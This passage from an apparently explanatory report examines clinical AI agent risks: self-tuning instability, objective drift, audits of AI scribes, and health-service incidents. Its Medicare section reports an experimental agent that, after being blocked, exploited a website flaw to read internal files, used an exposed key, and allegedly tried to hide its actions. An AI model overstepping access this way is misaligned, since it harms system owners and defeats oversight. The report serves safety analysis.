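For brain fog, the system swung between finding every case and finding none. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it found, fell to zero in the third and sixth rounds. Its accuracy in those rounds was still 95 to 97 per cent, because only 3 per cent of the notes recorded brain fog. In a set of 200 notes, that is six cases. A version with 95 per cent accuracy that found none of them must have produced these results:

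| System's answer | Notes with brain fog | Notes without brain fog |
|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0 | 4 |
| No brain fog | 6 | 190 |

The tuned version gave 190 correct answers out of 200 but missed every patient with brain fog. A program that always answered "no brain fog" would have been right in 194 cases, or 97 per cent. Balanced accuracy reveals the failure because it averages the success rates for notes with and without the symptom. The tuned version scored 49 per cent, the average of 0 per cent for notes with brain fog and 98 per cent for the others.

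Accuracy hid the collapse but did not cause it, because Pythia was tuning towards targets for sensitivity and false alarms. The more likely cause was the small number of cases. If the tuning notes also contained about six cases of brain fog, each one found or missed changed the measured sensitivity by about 17 percentage points. New wording could fit those six patients well and still miss others. An attempt to remove false alarms could then make the instructions too strict, and the next correction too loose. The instructions swung back and forth more than they drifted steadily, but either way the measure had stopped reflecting the real goal of finding brain fog in new patients.

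### Steering the tuning or choosing a past version

Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, a supervising agent instructed the system to try a different direction whenever a round brought no improvement. In the other, a selector chose the version that had scored best on the tuning notes after all seven rounds were complete.

The scores below are F1 scores on the checking notes. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and ranges from 0 to 1:

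F1 = 2 × cases found ÷ (2 × cases found + false alarms + missed cases)

| Symptom | Share of notes (%) | First round | Seventh round | With supervisor | With selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 12 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The supervisor made the results for brain fog worse. It raised the F1 score on the tuning notes to 0.47, but the resulting version found no cases in the checking notes. Each new direction gave the system another chance to find wording that fit the few known cases, and the supervisor judged success on those same cases. For the two more common symptoms, the supervised system did better than the unsupervised seventh round. The paper's broader conclusion that active intervention is counterproductive therefore rests mainly on brain fog, the rarest symptom.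 *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a Massachusetts General Hospital summary from the same research group, says that the supervisor intensified the swings, but the paper reports that it reduced them on the tuning notes.

The selector avoided the collapse because it could return to an earlier version. It used the tuning scores only after all the rounds had finished, so its choices could not influence the rewriting. For all three symptoms, it chose the first round over the six later ones. The second round would have been better for brain fog, with a score of 0.44. With so few cases, the tuning notes were a poor guide even for choosing among finished versions.

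Two of the paper's claims need qualification. Cagan and colleagues report that the selected version beat an expert word list for brain fog by 331 per cent, but the list had flagged every note, so it was easy to beat. They also say that performance fell more for rarer symptoms, but from the first round to the seventh, the F1 score fell by 45 per cent for shortness of breath and only 17 per cent for chest pain, which is rarer.

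Self-tuning can work better when designers control which changes the agent keeps. *MedRSI* (2026) describes a medical agent that builds and keeps new tools for tasks such as detecting glaucoma, an eye disease. After 20 rounds, its balanced accuracy was 88.7 per cent when it ignored how clinically serious different errors were, and up to 94.1 per cent when it took this into account. When the agent tested new tools on only one group of patients, it kept 39 tools but reached only 84.7 per cent after 30 rounds. This fits the explanation that a small or narrow test set lets poor changes through.

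Intervening during tuning can also help. In *SelfOp* (2026), a self-tuning computer-security agent reached 50 per cent accuracy on its validation tasks at the sixth step, then fell to the low 40s as repetitive additions to its instructions diluted the useful ones. Labelling each proposed change as new or already covered raised the peak to 62.5 per cent, but accuracy on separate test tasks rose only from 48 to 51 per cent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead trains a separate agent to bring others back to their goal during a task, without changing the models that do the work.

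Adler's practice could keep every past version of its agent and compare the versions on requests that staff never use for tuning. If one request in 50 involved a dangerous renewal, a random sample of 200 would contain only about four. An agent that approved all four would lose two percentage points of accuracy. The practice would therefore need to add many more dangerous cases and score them separately.

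### Evidence that drift can level off

Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing as a conversation gets longer. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's next-word probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's at the same point in a conversation. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage in a fixed format and an academic tone while the user made increasingly conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, they played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. The divergence fluctuated from turn to turn but did not keep rising. The researchers described this with a simple equation:

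Expected change by the next turn = a + b × current divergence

When b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall and a low one tends to rise. The expected change is zero at −a/b, which the paper calls the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was about 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal lowered the equilibrium to 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, reminders raised it slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. In the customer conversations, however, reminders lowered the average divergence of all three models tested.

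Drift can level off and still be unsafe, for example if an agent keeps skipping one kidney test in ten, month after month. In the customer conversations, a judge model rated how well the simulated customers kept to their goals and characters. The average rating was between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5 without reminders, and between 3.3 and 3.4 with them.

The measure is also indirect, because a model can differ from GPT-4.1 in harmless wording or agree with it on a mistake. The rewriting task lasted only eight turns, and the customer conversations were of similar length. Arike and colleagues found that drift increased over much longer temporary phases, after which agents had to change their behaviour. The two findings are compatible, because continuing the same behaviour for eight turns is easier than changing it after 64. Adler's renewal takes seven steps, so gradual drift within such a task may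 be a smaller danger than drift across months of retuning.

There appears to be no published long-term study of objective drift in a deployed clinical agent. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects, based on a simulation, that drift could affect nearly half of long-running agents and reduce their success rate by 42 per cent. The experiments with pressure and takeovers lasted dozens of steps, and Pythia's tuning lasted seven rounds. None of these studies can show how often a clinic's agent would drift over a year of ordinary use.

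A clinic could start testing for objective drift by giving its agent the same invented requests every month, including several with outdated kidney tests. If the agent passed fewer of the requests with outdated tests to a nurse over time, a change in the patients could not explain it, because the requests would be identical. To find the cause, staff would need a record of every change to the model, its instructions and its tools.

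## Reported incidents in health services

Experiments can measure how often an agent fails under chosen conditions. Reports of real incidents are much less systematic, but they describe failures that got past a working organisation's checks. Four cases from 2024 to 2026 can be reconstructed, some only in part.

None of the four incidents involves a clinical AI agent acting alone in patients' records. In Ontario, a general-purpose meeting assistant sent out a discussion of hospital patients. In London, a product made for medical practices drafted a false summary, which a member of staff filed. In Australia, an experimental agent broke into a government website that publishes health statistics. At Johns Hopkins, a worker moved the data to the AI tool.

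### A meeting assistant in hepatology rounds

On 23 September 2024, an AI meeting assistant called Otter.ai joined and recorded an Ontario hospital's online hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. The hospital had not approved its use. The main source is *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the provincial privacy regulator, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The regulator relied on what the hospital had reported, and the letter names neither the hospital nor the doctor involved.

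The incident began in June 2023, when a physician left the hospital and the organiser did not remove him from the meeting invitation. He had used his personal email address in the meeting group, against hospital policy. According to Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, the hospital deactivated his work email account, but this did not stop invitations to his personal address.

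In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device and gave it access to his calendar. He no longer attended the rounds, but the program found the meeting link, joined without notice and transcribed a discussion of seven inpatients. It then emailed a summary and access to the transcript to the people on the invitation, including him. The transcript contained the patients' names, sex, diagnoses, medical notes and treatment.

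The letter describes the recording as inadvertent but does not give the program's settings. The physician may have set the program to join every meeting in his calendar, or he may have accepted a default without noticing.

The recipient list had 65 names, so at most 65 people received the patients' information, though press reports often state that all 65 did. When the hospital asked everyone on the list to delete the email, 53 replied that they had deleted it or had never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

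The automatic email spread the data, but it also alerted the hospital to the recording. If the program had sent its summary only to its owner, the hospital might never have known that anyone had recorded the meeting.

The hospital cancelled the program's access to the meeting and told staff to remove similar tools from their devices. It also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording. He confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his own accounts, but did not respond to the request about Otter.ai. On 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the regulator and wrote to five of the patients. The other two had died. The hospital sent one patient's notice to an estate trustee and, finding no trustee for the other, placed the notice in that patient's electronic record.

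The hospital then blocked AI transcription tools on its network and revised its training and policies. The block probably would not have prevented this recording, because it applies to tools used on site and this program was working for someone outside. Two of the regulator's recommendations address the cause more directly. It recommended a virtual lobby, in which the host must admit each participant by hand, and an audit of how the hospital ends access when staff leave, including access to calendar invitations. The regulator also found that the hospital, as the organisation responsible for the data, should itself have asked Otter.ai for the deletion.

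In early 2026 the regulator published general guidance on AI transcription tools for health services, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The result was misrouted data, but none of the three causes fits well. There is no sign that the program misunderstood a request, that anyone tampered with its input, or that its goal shifted. It seems to have done what it was built to do, using access that should have ended 15 months earlier. A more capable model might have behaved the same way.

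Expiring access would have helped. In *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), Sean Kelly of Imprivata, which sells digital security products, recommends credentials that let an agent do one task for a specified time. Meeting invitations could expire in the same way unless the organiser renewed them.

### A worker's upload at Johns Hopkins

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the upload led to an investigation and that the patients were offered credit monitoring, which looks for signs of identity fraud.

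As in Ontario, patient data at Johns Hopkins reached a system that was not authorized to receive it. But at Johns Hopkins a person moved the data to the AI tool, and the same breach could have happened with an unapproved file-sharing website. The case is therefore a privacy breach involving AI, but not an agent failure.

The two cases also need different safeguards. Preventing uploads like those at Johns Hopkins would not stop an agent that arrives through an old invitation, as one did in Ontario. A hospital that ranked the cases by the number of patients notified might concentrate on uploads, because Johns Hopkins notified far more patients than the seven in Ontario.

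Much of the Ontario hospital's new training and policy concentrates on uploads. The hospital now warns staff that entering patient data into an unapproved tool is a privacy breach, although nobody there had entered anything. Under one new rule, which fits the hospital's own case much better, staff should check the list of participants for automated agents and remove them before discussing patients.

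### A false diagnosis in a London record

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to an annual eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. Nolan (2025) reported the case for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. Fortune reviewed the man's records and agreed not to name him.

His medical practice used Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps staff process incoming documents. For each document, Annie suggests a summary and medical codes, which a member of staff is supposed to check before filing.

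The false entry appeared around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed to probable angina (a symptom of heart disease), and did not mention tonsillitis. It also recorded type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with doses. The document it summarised supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

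Dr Matthew Noble, who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), said the mistake got into the record because the member of staff checking the summary was distracted while correcting it and saved the original version.

The man at first assumed the screening letter was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through the notes with him. He then requested his full records and found the entry labelled "generated by Annie AI".

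Nolan describes the link between the entry and the invitation as presumed. The presumption is reasonable, because screening services invite people whose records show diabetes and the patient had no other reason to receive the letter. There is stronger evidence that the text was false, since Fortune compared it with several of his other records.

The cause of the false text is less clear. The hospital's name and address look like placeholders from a sample document. The model may have invented the whole entry, or it may have accurately summarised a sample that someone had attached to the wrong file. A reviewer could catch an invented entry by comparing the summary with the original document, but a summary of a misfiled sample would match the original, so the reviewer would have to check that the document matched the patient. Anima Health did not answer Fortune's questions, and the NHS account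 does not address which of these happened.

The known harm was small. The man worried briefly, and nobody is reported to have treated him for diabetes or heart disease. But a false list of medicines could be dangerous in an emergency, when a doctor who has never met the patient may rely on the record. His age made the diagnoses easier to doubt. Angina and diabetes would have looked ordinary in a man of 70 with high blood pressure.

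Nolan reports no change to the tool or to the practice's procedures as a result. Anima Health and other British companies were seeking registration in a higher class of medical device.

This case resembles the invented heart failure diagnosis in Ruth Adler's chart, because the error moved from the record into another service. The consequence was a wrong workflow, since the man should never have received the invitation. If the model invented the entry, the cause was hallucination, which is not one of the three causes either.

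### Human error and system error

Noble called the London incident "a one-off case of human error". He said that Annie only makes suggestions and that a person must review every document. On this view, the practice's procedure was sound, but one member of staff failed to complete it.

Another NHS worker told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. In a commentary on the case, the newsletter rationals made the related objection that the system had generated the false content, and the safeguard depended on a person paying attention under ordinary working conditions.

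Both accounts can be true, because the false entry required both a seriously inaccurate draft from Annie and a reviewer who saved that draft instead of the corrected version. "Human error" describes the reviewer's mistake but does not explain why Annie's draft was so wrong.

A simple calculation shows why the NHS worker expected more such errors:

Expected false entries = documents × share with a false draft × share of false drafts that staff file

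As an invented example, suppose a group of practices processes 50,000 documents a year, one draft in 500 contains a false diagnosis, and staff fail to correct 2 per cent of those drafts. The tool would produce 100 false drafts a year, and about two would reach patients' records. Each would look like a one-off to the practice concerned. With ten times as many documents, the expected number reaching records would rise to 20 a year, even if reviewers were just as careful. No published figures show the real rates for Annie.

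The calculation also shows that the practice could justify the description "one-off" only if it knew how many false drafts its staff had corrected, as well as how many they had filed. The description is fair if this was the only false draft in years, but if staff corrected one every week, they had been preventing a regular fault from reaching patients.

The reviewer saw the mistake but then saved the original version of the summary, so more careful reading would not have helped. Software could prevent this error by warning anyone who tries to file the original version of a summary after starting to edit it. If the existing software made the two versions easy to confuse, its designers share responsibility for the slip. Whether it did is unknown, because there is no public description of the reviewer's screen.

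A similar argument applies to Ontario. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Rogue*, a legal commentary on the case, attributes the breach to two security lapses, the personal email address and the outdated invitation, and considers both unrelated to the AI tool itself. The lapses were human, but for 15 months they caused no known harm because the former physician did not attend the meetings. They led to a breach within weeks of his giving a program access to his calendar. The program removed the need for a person to decide to click the meeting link.

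These labels can affect who pays when a patient is harmed. According to rationals, the Medical Protection Society found in June 2026 that British product liability law does not clearly treat AI systems as products. An injured patient would therefore usually have to bring a negligence claim against the clinician or the NHS, while the developer would probably escape the strict liability that applies to defective products. The society called clinicians and the health service a potential "liability sink". It supports doctors facing legal claims and so has an interest in this conclusion, but its concern fits the London case, where the official explanation mentioned the reviewer's mistake and not the developer's.

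Regulation also depends heavily on the human reviewer. At the time of the incident, Annie was registered as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category. This registration requires a clinician to review the output before anyone acts on it or enters it in a record. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics and part-time family doctor, told Nolan that software takes on a medical purpose when it alters the original text instead of passively recording it. Under British rules, a tool may need the stricter Class 2a registration if people rely on its output to make decisions about care.

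In July 2026 the British regulator clarified how it treats software that listens to consultations. According to rationals, a product that only drafts or suggests codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device under the guidance, but one that acts without review is. The guidance may not apply to Annie, which reads documents. But the same reasoning would put a tool like Annie under lighter rules because a person checks its work, and that check failed in London.

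### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, acting without prior human review, gained access to non-public files on a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, gives researchers totals and averages about health care. It is separate from the systems that hold patients' claims.

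OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) gives the company's account of an incident involving an experimental model, along with an apology. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes it at length. OpenAI was training and evaluating the model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. The model was not a clinical agent, and no health service was using it. One of its tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics.

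The agent had difficulty finding the figures. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament. It then found a flaw in the page of the Medicare website where researchers request reports. The flaw let the agent make the server carry out instructions contained in a request, which the server should have treated as data. Without an account or password, the agent listed and read internal files and created a small test file on the server.

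Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the website had blocked the agent, which "didn't accept no for an answer". The rest of the timeline is mostly about delays:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website (earlier reports gave 18 June, probably the US date) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public |
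| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after its arrival |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the flaw exists |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes its apology |

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI found it only while reviewing past activity after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and then took four weeks to notify Services Australia. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had failed to detect the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

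### Established facts and open claims

The website held only aggregate data, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. The Australian government and OpenAI agree on this point, which is the most important one for patients. The forensic investigation that Albanese announced is a more independent check than OpenAI's review of its own agent.

OpenAI's account of what else the agent took has changed. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords or keys that open computer systems, but its September apology lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. This matters because credentials from a harmless website can sometimes open a more sensitive one. Before the apology, Albanese said the available evidence showed no wider compromise of the network.

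The first account of the agents' activity on three other government websites was also too reassuring. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the activity as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In its later statement, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system of Victoria's health department, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI found no access to individual medical records in either case.

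According to Bettelheim, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, made the more serious claim that the agent appeared to be trying to hide what it had done. He gives no details, and OpenAI's description of the files the agent read and wrote does not establish a motive. The claim should count as an allegation until investigators publish the agent's full trajectory.

The government has since closed the website and moved its data to more secure systems, according to the Vietnamese news report *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập* (Báo Quảng Ninh). The investigation will also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal liability. OpenAI has added network restrictions and monitoring and promised to set up an Australian task force with independent experts, according to *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (Anews, 2026).

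### Why the case matters for clinical agents

The agent's task was harmless, and a health researcher might give a similar one to a commercial product. Nobody asked the agent to test the website's security. The intrusion began when it could not find the answer by ordinary means, and clinical agents will often be unable to find information that way. If the agent at Adler's practice were refused access to her psychiatric notes, it should accept the refusal and tell a nurse. An agent that tried to get around the refusal might look for the same notes in an old referral letter or through another program.

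Its tools would determine how far it could get. OpenAI's agent found the flaw because it could write its own requests to websites, which an agent limited to a few fixed FHIR requests could not do.

Health services also have to protect their data from agents they do not run. Services Australia had not bought or approved OpenAI's agent, so rules for choosing and supervising its own AI tools would not have helped. Marles compared the website's protection to a fence that was not very high. Weak protection may have been reasonable for statistics of little interest to criminals, but an agent may try to get past it simply because the data appears to contain the answer to its question.

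The case cannot show how often a released product would behave this way. The model was experimental and had fewer safeguards, and OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It is unknown how often agents on similar tasks met a refusal and stopped.

### Causes and consequences

The cases fit the consequences in the earlier hazard table better than its causes:

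| Case | Who or what acted | Closest cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | A meeting assistant joined the meeting and sent the email | None of the three: access that should have ended | Data misrouting |
| Johns Hopkins | A worker uploaded the data | None of the three: a human action | Data misrouting |
| London | An AI tool drafted the entry and a member of staff filed it | None of the three: probably hallucination | Wrong workflow |
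| Medicare portal | A research agent broke into a website | Objective drift, tentatively | Unauthorised access that raised no alert, with no known loss of patient data |

How to classify the Medicare incident depends on what the agent was told. If its instructions limited it to published statistics, it dropped that condition while pursuing its task, which would be objective drift. If OpenAI expected the agent to respect this limit without writing it down, the failure would be closer to a misread instruction. OpenAI's statement describes what its models are supposed to do, but does not make clear what this agent was told.

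A hospital using the hazard table to prepare for such incidents would need to add at least two causes. One is access that remains in place after it is no longer needed, which a hospital can find by checking its invitations, accounts and permissions, without studying the agent. The other is fabrication, which can occur even when the instruction is clear and nobody has tampered with the input.

None of the four cases involved a known prompt injection, although the experiments suggest that many agents are vulnerable to it. Attackers may not yet consider clinical agents worth the effort, since few of these agents can act without approval. Some attacks may also have succeeded unnoticed. An email to the whole group revealed the Ontario recording, and a letter to a man who knew he was healthy revealed the London entry. A forged referral that diverted one patient's file might produce no such sign.

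## Audits, surveys and incident reporting

The incidents in Ontario, London and Australia prove that AI software can fail in working organisations, but they do not show how often it does, because incident reports leave out the number of opportunities to fail. Nobody knows how many hospital meetings have an outdated guest list, so uninvited recordings like the one in Ontario could be rare or common. The count of failures is usually incomplete too, because people can report only the failures they notice.

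In an audit, reviewers check every case in a fixed set, so they know both the number of failures and the number of cases. Two recent audits cover work that clinical agents depend on or may soon do, but neither tested an agent that could act on its own conclusions.

### Three AI scribes and 565 notes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Fifty-seven were recorded British primary care consultations with actors as patients, 45 were US outpatient visits, and 40 were scenarios the team wrote. One scribe produced two versions of each note, so there were 565 notes to check.

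A language model searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then compared each proposed error with the full note and transcript. They were told to reject it if they could reasonably defend what the scribe had written, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, which represent roughly 265 distinct errors because several searches often found the same mistake.

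At least one verified error appeared in 177 notes (31.3 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, is 27.0 to 35.6 per cent. The table shows some of the error types.

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication lists | 111 | 33 | A patient takes ibuprofen for cramps, but the note lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
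| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | The patient's name is inaudible, and the note gives it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | The note of a telephone consultation describes a physical examination |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The patient still has to arrange a heart tracing, but the note records it as performed that day |
| Options recorded as prescriptions | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics becomes two prescriptions |

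Some notes contained medication errors. One gave half the daily dose of paracetamol that the clinician had specified. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That entry could lead staff to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The invented identities are partly a product of the test, because the scribes had no access to a patient record. A scribe connected to an EHR would usually already have the patient's name and sex. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, 24.8 per cent of notes still contained an error.

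### How the standard changes the rate

Two clinicians checked small samples of the findings. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12, though the true share could still be as low as 76 per cent. The clinicians also judged all 13 of the proposed errors they saw that the models had rejected to be genuine. The models may have rejected many real errors, in which case the true error rate is higher. But the clinicians upheld nearly every error they saw, so the samples cannot rule out that clinicians tend to agree with any error pointed out to them.

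The team then reviewed about a fifth of the notes again, changing only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model accepted 9.3 per cent of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0 per cent under a lenient one. Between 28 and 97 per cent of these notes were counted as containing an error, depending on the standard. A hospital comparing two published error rates would therefore need to know how each team defined an error before drawing conclusions about the products.

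The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations. The rate was 43.4 per cent for the British recordings but only 18.3 per cent for the scenarios the team had filled with deliberate traps. Doctors also make mistakes in their notes. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study of its own product, which found hallucinations in 31 per cent of the AI notes and 20 per cent of physicians' notes for the same visits.

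### When an agent reads a wrong note

A doctor who remembers the consultation can correct a wrong note, but an agent that reads it later has only the text, and the clinician's signature makes the text look reliable. An agent acting on the notes in the audit might cancel a heart tracing that had not been done, or send a pharmacy prescriptions for both antibiotics when the patient was supposed to choose one.

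The same thing could happen to Ruth Adler. Suppose her doctor tells her she needs a new kidney test, but the scribe writes that she has had one. An agent that checks the notes for the test would treat the condition for a renewal as met. An agent that checks for a laboratory result would find only the old test and pass her request to a nurse. The practice could avoid the error by specifying which part of the record counts as proof of a test.

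The more notes an agent reads, the more likely it is to encounter an error. If 31.3 per cent of notes contained an error and the errors were independent, five notes would include at least one with an error about 85 per cent of the time (1 − 0.687⁵). The real figure is probably lower, because clinicians correct some drafts before signing them and errors cluster in difficult consultations. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors a signing clinician would catch.

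### Medication reviews on real NHS records

The other audit, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the coded records of real patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The model had to identify problems with each patient's medicines and propose what to do. An experienced clinician then judged its answers for 277 patients.

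The model flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly did not flag 83.1 per cent of those who had none. But it identified all the issues and proposed the right action for only 46.9 per cent of patients (confidence interval 41.1 to 52.8 per cent). An audit that checked only whether the model had flagged the right patients would have rated it much more highly. The stricter figure matters more for an agent, because the agent would carry out the proposed action.

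Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures in 148 patients. Failures to understand the context outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. In some, the model was overconfident or applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. In others, it lacked knowledge of how health care is delivered in practice. In a hypothetical example, a model might correctly identify that a drug needs a lower dose but tell the family doctor to change it at once, when a hospital specialist manages that drug and the doctor would normally write to the specialist first. An agent making this mistake would start the wrong workflow despite sound medical knowledge and a clear instruction.

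The 46.9 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary patients, because the team picked a third of its original sample for records that matched known signs of unsafe prescribing, and another third to resemble those patients in age and number of medicines. A single clinician made the judgements, and saw the model's answers while deciding, so may have been influenced by them. The model received only coded entries, without the free-text notes that might have explained an unusual prescription.

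Normand and colleagues found that they could not reliably check the model's answers against records of what doctors had done, so someone had to read the charts. In those records, 30.8 per cent of patients whose medication review had recorded a problem had their medicines changed within three months, compared with 30.2 per cent of those whose review had found none.

### What health leaders report

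Surveys are much cheaper than audits and cover many organisations at once. The most widely quoted survey on agents comes from the security company Imprivata. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 US health leaders responsible for identity security and AI strategy. Agents were already in production at 28 per cent of their organisations, and another 44 per cent were testing them.

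The headline figure of 72 per cent is the share of leaders who reported that people deploy "AI tools or agents" without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". An organisation where one department once installed a transcription app would count. Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, kept the qualification, but Bettelheim left it out. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* applied the number to agents specifically. Since only 28 per cent of organisations had agents in production, much of the unapproved software must have been something simpler or still on trial.

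The exact wording of the survey question is not public. Brinsa (2026) says in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* that Imprivata's report omits the questionnaire, response rate and survey dates, and ends with a product pitch. In March 2026, Imprivata launched a product for managing agents' access to hospital systems (Imprivata, 2026), so it gains if hospitals believe they have lost control of their agents. This interest does not make the answers false, but it is a reason to want the question's exact wording.

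Other surveys give very different adoption rates. McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare* reports that 19 per cent of organisations have implemented agents. In Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), 52.7 per cent of 182 organisations had at least one agent in use, though the firm chose its participants deliberately and warns that the result is not a national rate. In a random sample of 250, chance would move Imprivata's 28 per cent by only about six percentage points either way. Differences in who answered and what they counted as an agent probably explain most of the gap.

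### What opinions can establish

A survey of leaders is good evidence of what they believe and sometimes of what they have done, but weaker evidence of anything they would have to measure. Imprivata's respondents estimated that agents are used in 33 per cent of clinical workflows, but only 28 per cent of organisations had agents in production. Even if those organisations used agents in every clinical workflow, the average across all organisations would be 28 per cent if no others used them. The estimate must therefore either include trials or leave out organisations without agents.

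The number of reported problems also depends on how hard people look for them. Brinsa notes that unapproved deployments were more common in organisations where a chief AI officer oversees AI strategy (73 per cent) than in those where the head of information security does (44 per cent). Chief AI officers may be laxer, or they may discover more of the unapproved deployments.

Some organisations would find it hard to count their agents' failures because the agents share clinicians' identities. In 35 per cent of organisations, agents in clinical work operate under a clinician's identity, and another 46 per cent use a mix of clinicians' identities and separate software accounts. If the agent at Adler's practice logged in as a nurse, the EHR's log might show that the nurse had ordered the lisinopril. The practice would then be unable to count the agent's orders or its errors.

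ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, asked more directly about errors. Of 124 respondents, mostly managers of quality, safety and risk, 31 per cent had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. In 9 per cent of cases, respondents reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of people, so a manager who saw one error counts the same as one who saw a hundred. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many outputs the respondents' organisations produced.

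Public discussion is an even poorer guide to how often clinical agents fail. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, classified 6,514 Reddit posts. Of these, 31.6 per cent were about human oversight and 0.24 per cent, or about 16 posts, were about the security of agents and automated workflows. People cannot complain about an error they don't notice, and few have knowingly dealt with a clinical agent.

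### Who has to report what

In August 2026 ECRI began accepting reports of AI errors through its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Clinicians and health organisations can report any AI error or near miss in patient care, free and in confidence. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, providers and regulators when it identifies a hazard. It expanded the network because no central system in US health care tracks how often AI tools give wrong answers or how often those answers reach patients.

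Reporting to ECRI is voluntary. Two federal schemes are compulsory, but they apply to particular kinds of harm:

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification under HIPAA | Health-care providers and insurers | Uses or disclosures of unsecured PHI that the law does not permit, unless the risk that someone has compromised the data is low | To patients within 60 days of discovery. To the government at the same time if 500 or more people are affected, otherwise once a year |
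| Medical-device reporting to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | Usually within 30 days |
| Medical-device reporting to the FDA or the manufacturer | Hospitals and similar facilities, but not doctors' offices | Deaths and serious injuries | Within 10 working days |
| ECRI's network | Anyone in health care who chooses to | Suspected AI errors and near misses | No deadline |

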